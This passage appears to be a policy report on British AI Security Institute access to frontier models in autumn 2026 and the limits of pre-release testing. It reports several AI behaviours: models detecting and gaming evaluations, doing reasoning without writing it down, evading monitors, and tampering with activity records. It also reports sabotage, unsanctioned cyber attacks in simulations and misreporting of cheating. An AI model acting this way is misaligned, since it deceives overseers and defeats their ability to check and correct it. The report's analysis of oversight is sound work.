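The King's gathering took place on 17 September, 16 days after Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without a British test. *We will not lose control of our destiny* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 30 executives, policymakers and researchers took part, and that the Ditchley Foundation, a charity that hosts private policy discussions, ran the talks. *The king and AI* (ABC News, 2026) lists guests including Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia; Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind; and Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer. Narayan and a representative from Anthropic also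 attended.

The King asked for "sufficient means of control before it is all too late". The delegates discussed whether a shared set of principles could guide the use of AI, but the executives made no public commitments. Huang argued in his speech that each company was responsible for testing its products and holding back unsafe ones, which is nearly the opposite of the institute's purpose. If the gathering helped Narayan, it was probably by bringing him together with senior people from the companies whose models he wanted access to.

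Andy Burnham, the prime minister, met President Trump for the first time in New York on 22 September. The New Indian Express' *Britain's Burnham seeks common ground with Trump at UN* (2026) reported that Trump had called him "a nice guy" but "unfortunately" a liberal. In his speech to the General Assembly that day, Burnham announced that Britain was developing an AI defence partnership with the United States to protect critical national infrastructure, according to *UK PM Andy Burnham Tells UN* (2026). Carter's *British PM Burnham touts AI alliance with US* (2026) described him as presenting Britain as a possible bridge between countries. But he also wanted to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to push for global AI rules, which Trump rejects, according to Stan's *'Rise to this moment'* (2026).

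It is hard to give these two events most of the credit, because both came before 24 September, when a senior administration official was still defending American priority to Politico as policy for every new frontier model. This suggests that neither Burnham nor Narayan had yet persuaded the White House. British and American officials may have kept talking in New York after the leaders met, since the Assembly's annual debate lasts about a week. But the decisive conversations most likely took place in late September or early October, and ministers have not described them.

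### The Telegraph's report

On 11 October, the evening before Narayan's speech, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reinstated the institute's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Narayan privately lobbied for it (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

The Straits Times summarised the same story more cautiously, saying that American developers could now give Britain early access "without running afoul" of the administration. On this account, Washington had withdrawn an objection but had not told anyone to hand over a model. OpenAI and Anthropic would again be free to choose whether to cooperate with the institute, as they had been in the summer.

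Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the story, and none of them seems to have confirmed it publicly since. The reversal is therefore less well sourced than the original request, which a senior American official defended and a British official confirmed. The evidence for the reversal is The Telegraph's report and a statement by a British minister who had good reason to announce a success. However, the White House could easily have denied the story, and there is no sign that it did.

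Some reports of the reversal also exaggerated what Washington had originally done. Butcher wrote that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing models. Muncaster (2026) wrote in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that the administration had blocked access by any testing body outside the United States. The September reports described a request to two companies about one institute, and no order has come to light.

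### What Narayan wrote and said

One of the written statement's seven headed sections covers testing. In it, Narayan wrote that Britain had been working with the labs and the US government so that the institute could "retain access" to the most powerful models "before they're released". He also confirmed that the institute's scientists were carrying out "rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models", including Gemini 4 Argon.

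In the first sentence, Narayan states the aim of the work without announcing that it had succeeded. In the second, he describes work under way but omits the phrase "before they're released". He did not tell Parliament whether Gemini 4 Argon was still unreleased when the institute got it, or whether the institute had any other unreleased model. A reader would naturally conclude from the two sentences together that Britain had secured access to unreleased models and was already using it. Narayan probably meant that, and he told Bloomberg he was confident about future access, but he did not state it explicitly to Parliament.

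The Cabinet Office's press release was even vaguer, naming no company or model. It said scientists were evaluating the latest generation of advanced models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government".

Gemini 4 Argon was also an odd example to choose. Press reports in September said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back, and nobody had reported that Google was withholding anything. A test of a Google model is therefore weak evidence that the other two companies had started sharing again. It would be stronger evidence if Google had privately received the same request, and The Telegraph's inclusion of Google DeepMind makes that somewhat more likely.

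The government may have had innocent reasons for naming only Google. It does not usually disclose which models the institute is testing, so naming even one was an exception. Google may have agreed to be named, or OpenAI and Anthropic may have had no new model ready that week. But readers could not tell from the official texts whether Anthropic was cooperating again.

In his speech, Narayan compared the present with the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories, he said, but they achieved little until the state created an inspectorate in 1833, with just four inspectors. He argued from this that government needs expert institutions as well as laws, and then praised the AI Security Institute. The comparison is a little awkward for him, because the 1833 Act gave the inspectors a right to enter the mills, while the institute can test only what a company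 gives it.

Most of the package was about defence rather than testing. Two pilot programmes had used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 government departments, and Narayan announced an urgent extension of the work. He gave no breakdown by seriousness, so the total is a poor guide to how dangerous the flaws were. Muncaster reported that a separate central monitoring service had helped cut the time taken to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. The government also began planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm, said it would look at changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the House of Lords, and promised to explore ways of verifying companies' claims about their AI systems. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, was to lead a cyber defence programme, with a National Cyber Action Plan to follow.

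### Why some reports had "keep" and others "again"

Journalists disagreed on whether Britain was keeping its access or regaining it. In one version of the headline on Stan's article about the announcement, the UK was set to "keep testing" OpenAI and Anthropic models, and in another it was about to "again test" them.

| Account | Description of the access | Companies or models named |
|---|---|---|
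| Narayan, written statement | Britain worked "to retain" it | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Cabinet Office, press release | Evaluations "now" under way | None |
| The Straits Times, on The Telegraph's story | Washington "reversed a decision" | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Butcher, on The Telegraph's story | Washington "reinstated" it | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| Stan, partly on Bloomberg's interview | Both "keep" and "again" | OpenAI and Anthropic |
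| Muncaster, on the speech | Testing has "resumed" | Gemini 4 Argon |

Considering the companies separately resolves part of the disagreement. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 and reportedly Claude Opus 5.5, so "again" is the better word for its models. OpenAI had given the institute GPT-6 Astra in late August and then reportedly launched two smaller models without a British test, so any interruption lasted weeks. For Google, "keep" may be right.

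The government obviously preferred the word "retain". It is defensible for the arrangement as a whole, since the institute never lost access to every company's models at once. Using it also let Narayan avoid telling Parliament that an ally had interfered with a British security body, or that Anthropic had gone along with it. His statement mentions neither the White House request nor Mythos 5.1.

The word "resumed" could also mislead readers, because the institute itself had paused its riskiest cyber tests after the July incident and was only restarting them in October. Someone who learned on 13 October that testing had resumed could easily credit Washington with ending that pause.

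### What nobody published

Neither the two governments nor the companies published the terms on which access returned. The gaps include:

- Whether a written agreement exists at all. The White House seems to have made its September request privately, and officials could have withdrawn it in a phone call.
- How long the arrangement lasts. It could cover all future models, or only those that were close to release in October.
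- Whether American officials still test first.
- Whether it covers models that go only to approved users, such as Mythos 5.1.
- How deep the access goes, and how long before a launch it begins.
- What Britain offered in return, if anything. The Americans might have asked for the institute's results, for new security rules or for limits on what it publishes.

The order of testing is the most important of these, because it was the subject of the dispute. The available accounts differ. Stan described the October decision as reversing a US move "that put White House checks first", which suggests that American officials would no longer have priority. The Straits Times said the original request was that developers not share models with the institute "before release". If that was what Washington withdrew, the institute can test before release, but American officials may still get the model first.

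A compromise of that kind would have suited both governments. The White House could keep its policy of going first, and Narayan could truthfully say that his scientists saw models before the public did. But the British would get only the time the Americans did not use. If the institute received a model three days before launch, for example, that would still count as access before release, but it could do very little with the model in that time.

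The promise is also unclear about restricted models. Narayan wrote about access to models "before they're released", but Anthropic had already launched Mythos 5.1 for approved American users in September, so the promise, taken literally, came too late for that model. The institute might still have obtained it in October, as part of the "latest generation" it was evaluating, but Narayan did not list it. Whether the promise covers the next such model depends on what counts as a release. If only a general launch counts, a developer could give a powerful hacking model to dozens of companies for months and still maintain that it had not released it. The institute would then have no claim to see the model, although such models worry the government most.

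### Why Washington may have changed course

Lobbying is the only explanation supported by direct reporting. The Telegraph credited Narayan, and his own account is consistent with that. Lobbying is also the explanation that makes the British government look best, and it does not explain why the Americans listened.

The Straits Times carried a broader interpretation, that the change signalled "a softer stance" by the administration on international AI safety work. The report said that Trump had repeatedly dismissed binding safety requirements, but that this seemed to be changing, as his new AI task force had said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. That statement came two days before The Telegraph's story, so the two may be connected.

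It is a weak one, however, because incident reports give Washington more information about American companies without requiring it to share anything with an ally. An administration could want both more reporting at home and fewer foreign testers without contradicting itself. Nor had Trump come to favour regulation. Butcher noted that Trump had argued that American developers should largely police themselves, and had recently presided as AI companies signed a self-regulatory White House accord on superintelligence. The 9 October statement does suggest that officials were taking incidents more seriously. On the eve of the King's gathering, OpenAI disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, ABC News reported. Officials worried by such cases may have seen more value in a second set of tests, but that is an inference.

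The remaining explanations are also inferences, and some of them fit the timing better.

The hold may have ended because it had served its purpose. Reuters reported in September that it had a temporary aim, to secure American systems before partners got new models. By 11 October American defenders had had Mythos 5.1 for almost six weeks, and the models launched on 22 September were already on sale, so there was little left to gain by keeping either from the British. If that is why the hold ended, Washington did not change its position much, and it could make the same request about the next model that alarms it.

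The institute had also repaired its security and announced its new controls on 1 October, ten days before The Telegraph's report. An American official who had read about British test agents deceiving real people would therefore have had less reason to object in October than in September. But no American official has publicly cited the July incident as a reason for imposing or lifting the hold, so the dates are the only evidence of a connection.

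The planned defence partnership gave Washington a reason to keep Britain informed, since the two countries can hardly defend infrastructure together against AI attacks if one can't measure what the models can do. But that reason can't have been enough on its own, because the American official was still defending the policy of going first two days after Burnham announced the partnership.

Shutting out the institute protected the models less than it might seem. Butcher reported that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the institute, told The Guardian that the AI companies' security was not good enough to stop a hostile country from stealing their models. During a British test, the model usually stays on the developer's computers. If Irving is right, a foreign intelligence service could steal it more easily from the developer than through the institute in London, although British testers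 could still leak what they learn from it.

The most likely explanation combines several of these. Britain pressed hard when its institute had just fixed its most embarrassing problem and the September models no longer needed protecting, so Washington gave up little by agreeing. This would also explain the missing terms, because officials who had made an informal request could drop it informally, without conceding that they had been wrong to make it.

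### "Clear-eyed about the permanence"

Bloomberg asked Narayan whether the arrangement would last. He said he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models, according to Stan. But he added that a country relying on "someone else's technology" has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The two remarks are compatible, because Narayan was confident about the models then on their way but would not vouch for later ones. He was right to be careful, because access now depends on two decisions that Britain does not control. The developer has to offer the model, as before, and the White House has to not ask the developer to withhold it. The second condition hardly mattered before the summer of 2026. In September a private request from the White House was apparently enough to change that, and nothing the White House is known to have agreed to in October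 prevents it from making another.

The public would not necessarily find out soon, either. Mythos 5.1 had been out for about a week before the Financial Times reported that the institute had not received it. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 2025, the public found out after about five months.

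## October to December 2026: which models were tested and what the tests could show

The AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 before its release on 9 November, the clearest sign that Britain had regained early access after Anthropic withheld the previous model, Mythos 5.1. Much less is public about Google's and OpenAI's models. The institute's results that autumn also gave reasons to doubt how much any test before release can establish, because new models often suspect that they are being tested and can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

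### The record after 12 October

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, while organisations have to apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes for cyber security and the life sciences. The British testers received a pre-release version with its safeguards off, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December findings.

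The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the model's system card two days after the launch. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on the institute's tests in the card's chapter on alignment, which concerns whether a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. So the institute tested the model's tendencies as well as its hacking skill.

Anthropic limited Mythos 5.2 to approved users but still gave it to the institute before release, which is some evidence that the October promise covers such models. This is only one launch, though, and public accounts don't show whether American officials had the model first.

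Narayan named Gemini 4 Argon on 12 October without saying whether it was still unreleased, and the evidence on it has hardly improved since. In December 凤凰网科技 reported that Argon had written in its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem, that evaluators were reading that text. The article does not make clear whether this happened in a British test or in one of Google's.

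OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*. Neither the company nor the government has publicly confirmed a British test of it. As of 17 November, the AI Security Institute's list of publications had no post devoted to GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon or Fable 5.2. This is not a sign of refusal, because the institute keeps most of its tests private and can be slow to publish the rest. Its post on GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in simulations appeared 25 days after that model's release, although the institute had received the model beforehand.

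The December findings also cover a model code-named DERWENT, the newest the institute had tested. The institute did not name the model's developer, possibly because the model was still unreleased or because the developer had asked for anonymity.

| Model | Did the AISI have it before release? | Known depth of access | Public findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not stated; tests under way by 12 October | Not public | Wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning, possibly in Google's own test |
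| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Yes | Version with safeguards off | Often considered whether it was in a test; results in the December report |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | No public confirmation | Not public | None known |
| "DERWENT" | Not stated | Not public | Included in the December comparison |

Press accounts of these tests do not give their length. This is a serious gap, because outsiders cannot tell whether the tests were thorough or lasted only a few days. For Mythos 5.1, readers know that METR had ten working days with the model, so they can judge how cautiously to take its assessment.

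### Little time and few attempts

In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were already getting far less time with models before release, while the cost of the computing they needed was rising sharply. Both problems reduce how many times testers can run a model, which makes rare behaviour in particular harder to detect.

If an agent does something dangerous once in every thousand tasks, testers who run it 300 times have about a 74% chance of never seeing the behaviour (0.999 to the power of 300). They would need roughly 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Customers of a popular model run far more than 3,000 tasks a day.

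The cost depends on the task. Anthropic charges $8 for every million tokens that Mythos 5.2 reads and $40 for every million it writes. In April, the institute allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt on its cyber range. At the public price, one attempt that used them all would cost at least $800, and 3,000 attempts at least $2.4 million. Developers may let the institute use their models for free, and many simulations need far fewer tokens. But nobody will run the longest and most realistic tasks thousands of times in the weeks before a launch.

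Short tests are better at comparing models. In April the AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage at roughly twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.6, and that the newer Opus 4.7 did not seem to share the problem. A modest number of runs can reveal a difference that large. The institute cautioned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios, so the rates may be quite different in others.

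A test shortly before launch also comes too late for some risks. On the day of Narayan's announcement, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said that risks were emerging earlier, "during AI development itself". A company may use a new model on its own research for weeks before any outsider sees it. A test in the final fortnight cannot prevent the model from damaging the company's systems or escaping its limits during those weeks.

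### Models that recognise a test

A test is informative only if the model behaves in it roughly as it would in ordinary use. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may then give the answers evaluators want, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Small inconsistencies in a simulated company's data, or a tool that responds unnaturally, can be enough for a model to recognize the test.

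The AI Security Institute learned how hard such clues are to remove when it put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside a closed environment on its own research platform. It reported in April that, despite the initial countermeasures, the agent named the organisation running it, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research there.

In one test before its launch, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. This does not mean it concluded that it was, or that it behaved differently as a result. But the remaining runs were too few to check for a difference in behaviour by comparing the two groups.

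Suppose a model never misbehaves in 100 test runs. The testers can be fairly confident that its true rate of misbehaviour is below about 3%, because a higher rate would produce a clean record less than one time in 20 (the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/100)). But the model may have behaved well only because it suspected a test. If it raised that possibility in all but four runs, the testers have only those four from which to judge how it behaves when it suspects nothing. The same calculation with four in place of 100 gives a limit of 53%, so they could not rule out that the model misbehaves in half of all such runs. Even those four runs may not help much, since they may involve unusual tasks, or the model may have suspected a test without writing it down.

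Tests can also overstate how badly a model will behave. A model that misbehaves because it thinks the situation isn't real might behave better when a customer uses it, though the July incident shows why nobody should count on that.

OpenAI responds by using several kinds of evidence. Besides running fixed tests, it monitors models during training and in use inside the company, and it uses auditing agents to look for misbehaviour. Ordinary work is better than any artificial scenario for observing how a model behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested, because the work is real. An outside tester can use this evidence only if the developer shares it.

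### Abilities that appear after the test

A model's score depends on its tools, the computing power available and the skill of the people running it. Any of these can improve after the test while the model stays the same.

One of Anthropic's own exercises with Mythos 5.2 illustrates the problem. Experts used the model on two difficult research tasks, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths. In system card passages that Mowshowitz quotes, 13 of 16 participants on the first task and 14 of 16 on the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

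That low ceiling is reassuring, but the teams also had significant operational problems that Anthropic said did not necessarily come from the model. Some came from particular products and from how the model used tools. A company can fix a clumsy interface in a month, and the same model might then produce better plans than it did in the exercise. Other weaknesses, such as a tendency to overestimate how new an idea was, seem to come from the model itself.

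Mowshowitz thought the improvement was modest and that there was little chance it had crossed a dangerous line. But he doubted that the method would give advance warning of a large jump in a later model. His objection is reasonable, because if every model does slightly better than the last, the test gives no obvious point at which to stop.

Safeguards can also look stronger in a test than they later prove to be. In February the AI Security Institute published a new automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An unchanged filter that withstood every known attack in January might have failed in February. Testers therefore also need access after release, to try new attacks on models that have already passed.

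### Reasoning that testers can no longer read

Reading a model's reasoning has been one of the best ways to address these problems. In April, for example, the AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was significantly more likely to produce outputs that were misleading compared with its own reasoning. The institute needed access to both the reasoning and the outputs to find this.

Researchers from the institute, the leading companies and several universities recommended this kind of check. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Bengio, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) called it a unique opportunity for safety, because current systems "think" in human language, which people can check for an intent to misbehave. The paper acknowledged that the method would miss some misbehaviour.

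The opportunity to monitor models now appears to be shrinking. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews and other research to assess how oversight might deteriorate. AISI then tracked the properties relevant to monitorability in its tests before release. On 2 December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

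One experiment measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing out their working. The testers rated each problem by how long a strong student competitor would need to solve it. GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model in the comparison.

These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty. An outside group using its own set of tasks reached a compatible but much less precise result. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the length of task that Astra completes half the time without written reasoning between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly everything in the set. The same group had earlier forecast that models would reach 30 minutes around the end of the decade, so even the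 middle of its new range would mean that the ability arrived about three years early.

Testers used to be able to assume that a model had to write down its thinking to do something difficult. Astra's work on the mathematics problems considerably weakens that assumption, but it does not show that Astra can plan 40 minutes of sabotage in secret. A mathematics problem is self-contained, while an attack on a company takes many steps and depends on what the agent finds along the way.

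A second experiment asked models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still struggled to keep it up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The experiment tested only whether models could do this when told to. The institute gave no figure for how often they leave content out unasked in ordinary use, which is what an overseer would most like to know.

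AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also covers monitors that companies use on working agents. In the tests behind it, recent models evaded a monitor that checked only their actions more often than earlier models did.

Google DeepMind also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its predecessors, and OpenAI reported a significant decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI found that agents write noticeably less reasoning when told they are being monitored. Its agents had tried to tamper with records of their own activity, according to 凤凰网科技, but their reasoning remained transparent in those cases, so investigators could still use it. METR found no evidence that a model had successfully tampered with its reasoning.

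The AI Security Institute considers monitoring useful when bad behaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves. Asking models about their behaviour is a poor substitute for monitoring. When the institute questioned models in July about cheating in its tests, the models often said that what they had done was allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

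### What METR could conclude from Anthropic's documents

Evaluators who cannot learn enough from a model's behaviour can examine the company instead, as METR did in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR assessed the argument and evidence for that claim, including examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

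METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. This argument weakens as models become more capable, unless the safeguards improve as well, and Anthropic released a more capable model less than three weeks after the review appeared.

METR was much more critical of the evidence, calling the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." It was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. Because of the withheld examples, it also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

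This last finding is the most useful for comparison with the British tests. METR could judge how well Anthropic monitors its own agents because the company showed it confidential material, which gave METR a worse opinion of the monitoring than the public report alone would have.

Access to documents also has a weakness, because the company chooses what to show and an outsider may not know what to ask for. The two approaches work best together, since testers can use the documents to decide which failures to look for and then check whether the documents describe the model accurately. No published account shows that the British institute had material comparable to METR's for any model released after 12 October.

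### The directors' letter

De Zoete and Burnikell, the institute's two directors, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November, and the institute published the letter the next day. They told him that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

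Companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and the directors also judged in their letter that self-improvement without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". Shortly before the launch of Mythos 5.2, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three, as Mowshowitz noted. If models improve faster, testers have less time with each one, and their results go out of date sooner.

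Burnham read the letter's main conclusion to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. The directors believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they said they "remain highly uncertain". Burnham used the letter to support the international agreement he hoped to reach during Britain's presidency of the G20, and set out principles for the agreement that day.

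The directors were admitting to the person they report to that their own staff's methods might not be good enough. That is awkward for a testing body, though a sceptic could point out that an institute whose budget depends on concern about AI has a reason to sound worried. The published evidence supports the directors on the methods. Their monitoring report came out three days after the date on the letter, and METR had reached a similar view of Anthropic's safety case in October. Their broader forecast is much less certain, as they said themselves.

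### Why imperfect tests are still worth running

These limits mainly weaken the evidence from tests that find no faults. If testers get past a safeguard, it has a flaw, even if they had little time or the model suspected it was being tested. A government should therefore take a failure seriously and be slow to treat a pass as proof of safety.

The best-known repair followed early access that Anthropic described in 2025. Anthropic said that British and American government testers found a universal jailbreak, and that it redesigned the safeguard to address the underlying weakness instead of just blocking that attack.

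Tests can also warn a government about a problem that the developer has not solved. On 28 September the AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had already released the model, but organisations using it as an agent could still limit its access. Ministers need such warnings for their own systems too. Burnham told the committee on 30 November that there had been more AI-assisted cyber attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, and that attackers appeared to have used AI in one on the work and pensions ministry.

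Taylor and colleagues could compare models from competing companies in the monitoring report because those companies had given the institute early access, in at least one case with the safeguards off. Each developer can track its own models but not its rivals' unreleased ones. If Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.2, as it had withheld Mythos 5.1, the comparison would have lacked one of the strongest models of the autumn, and the public would have had to rely on Anthropic's account of how closely people could still monitor it.

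## Autumn 2026: should access stay voluntary or be required by law

In a BBC interview on 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal requirement for independent tests of new models. On 18 November, a committee of MPs had listed the lack of legal powers over access as one of ten gaps in Britain's AI safety arrangements. The September interruption had made that gap hard to ignore, because nobody involved had broken a British rule.

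### The AI bill that Labour promised

Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the handful of companies building the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's legislative plans, repeated the aim but named no bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that a new law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and move the institute to arm's length from ministers. The law would have kept the terms officials had negotiated and made it illegal for a company to abandon them.

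According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, ministers were drafting this bill to deal with the public-safety risks of frontier AI, while existing regulators handled the rest. The bill never reached Parliament. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it to stay in step with the new Trump administration. By that summer, they were talking about a broader bill that would also cover copyright. In June 2026, a member of the House of Lords was still asking the government to put its AI principles into statute, and quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, as calling the government's approach "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

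Pressure grew after the summer's incidents. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, that the government was keeping the "full range of potential interventions under consideration". Politico reported the White House's request the next day.

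At the Labour Party conference, Narayan was much less keen on legislation. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would outstrip human control. Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build one, he said, and its copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier model there. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said the copyright claim overstated the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, but probably not a prosecution.

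Narayan's argument also does not apply to testing. The models that worry the institute come from American companies, and a British rule about training does not cover a model trained in California. When Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI in London, it had to drop its claim over training because it accepted that there was no evidence the training took place in Britain.

### Why ministers prefer to ask

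Reynolds's main fear is that Britain would pass a law and then find that it had "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He thinks compulsory tests would be counter-productive and that no country could impose them alone, since the race is largely between the United States and China. The Guardian reported the same day that officials have a narrower worry, that the institute might lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. According to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026), Reynolds wants to leave oversight to sector regulators.

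Another argument for voluntary access is that companies may share less with a body that can punish them, even if they would not leave. A model with its safeguards off and notes on what went wrong in training could be used as evidence against the developer. If the recipient could fine the company or block its product, the company's lawyers would advise it to hand over the minimum. Anthropic has voluntarily given government testers unfinished versions of its models and internal security information, which is probably more than a cautious official would have required by law.

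The best evidence for this view is that the institute got early access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 and the European Union did not, even though the EU had an AI law.

But a state can compel disclosure without threatening punishment. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch can legally require airlines to provide evidence after a crash, but it looks for causes rather than assigning blame. A separate regulator deals with any breach of the rules. Parliament could similarly give the AI Security Institute a right to receive models and leave any penalties to a regulator. Companies would still worry that their secrets might reach the regulator, so the separation would have to be strict.

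Voluntary terms are also quicker to change. The institute rebuilt its security in two months after the July incident and could resume testing without Parliament approving new rules. A statute that listed the tests officials thought important in 2023 would already look dated. Ministers could avoid most of this problem by putting a short duty in the law and the details in a code they can revise, though even a code takes longer to change than an agreement between two organisations.

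As for companies leaving, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulatory friction. These figures support Reynolds less than they appear to. Britain had no frontier AI law, so such a law cannot explain its 7%. The EU did have one, and about nine releases in ten still arrived on time. A badly designed British duty might delay or deter more releases, because Britain is a smaller market, but the figures do not suggest that developers abandon a rich market as soon as it regulates them.

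### Why MPs want a duty

Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats, published its report on 18 November. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praised the institute's work but said that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release". Such cooperation also does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that anybody will act when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

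Access is only one of the ten gaps. Several of the others would matter even if the institute received every model:

- Nobody has defined which risks are acceptable, so a test has no agreed pass mark.
- Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release or let anyone verify their claims.
- No rules cover what a company does with a model internally before launch.
- The government has no power to restrict or halt a release.

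The MPs also want mandatory incident reporting, stronger safeguards for models that nobody can withdraw after release, clearer liability and better protection for whistleblowers. They proposed a general duty on developers to prevent harm, alongside narrower laws, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. Their case was partly economic. They wrote that AI might add up to £38 billion a year to British output, but that people will not adopt systems they do not trust.

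A legal duty to submit models would have given Anthropic and OpenAI a stronger reason to refuse the White House's private request in September than goodwill towards the British. They could have replied that British law required them to submit the model, and Washington would have had to drop the request or issue an order open to challenge. If it had issued one, like the export order of 12 June, a company caught between the two laws would almost certainly have obeyed the American one and kept the product out of Britain. A duty would therefore protect access much better against informal pressure than against a formal US order.

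Dependence may also affect what the institute publishes, since a tester that needs access to a company's next model has a reason to go easy on the current one. The institute named Anthropic and OpenAI in its account of the July incident and published unflattering results about GPT-6 Astra. But it has left some models and developers unnamed, and British ministers never publicly criticised Anthropic for withholding Mythos 5.1. Each of these choices has an innocent explanation, but outsiders cannot tell whether the reason was tact or ordinary confidentiality.

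Onwurah's letter raised a related concern about Matt Clifford, who had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest". Clifford had explained the first access promises to MPs in 2023. A law on testing would not remove such conflicts, but it would make access depend less on personal ties.

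Some people who want more testing do not ask for a law. Constantin reports that Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, called for testing before release to become the norm. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that goodwill is no longer certain, and count 17 days between the report of the White House request and the report of its reversal. But they would rather widen the institute's work so that any one company's cooperation matters less.

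### What British law could reach

Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. His committee had acknowledged the limit of that power in its report, since American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. Parliament has no practical way to make a company in San Francisco hand over a model that it has not offered to anyone in Britain.

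Applied to the cases of the past two years, a duty tied to sale or use in Britain would have had uneven results:

| Case | Would the duty apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol | Yes | On general sale |
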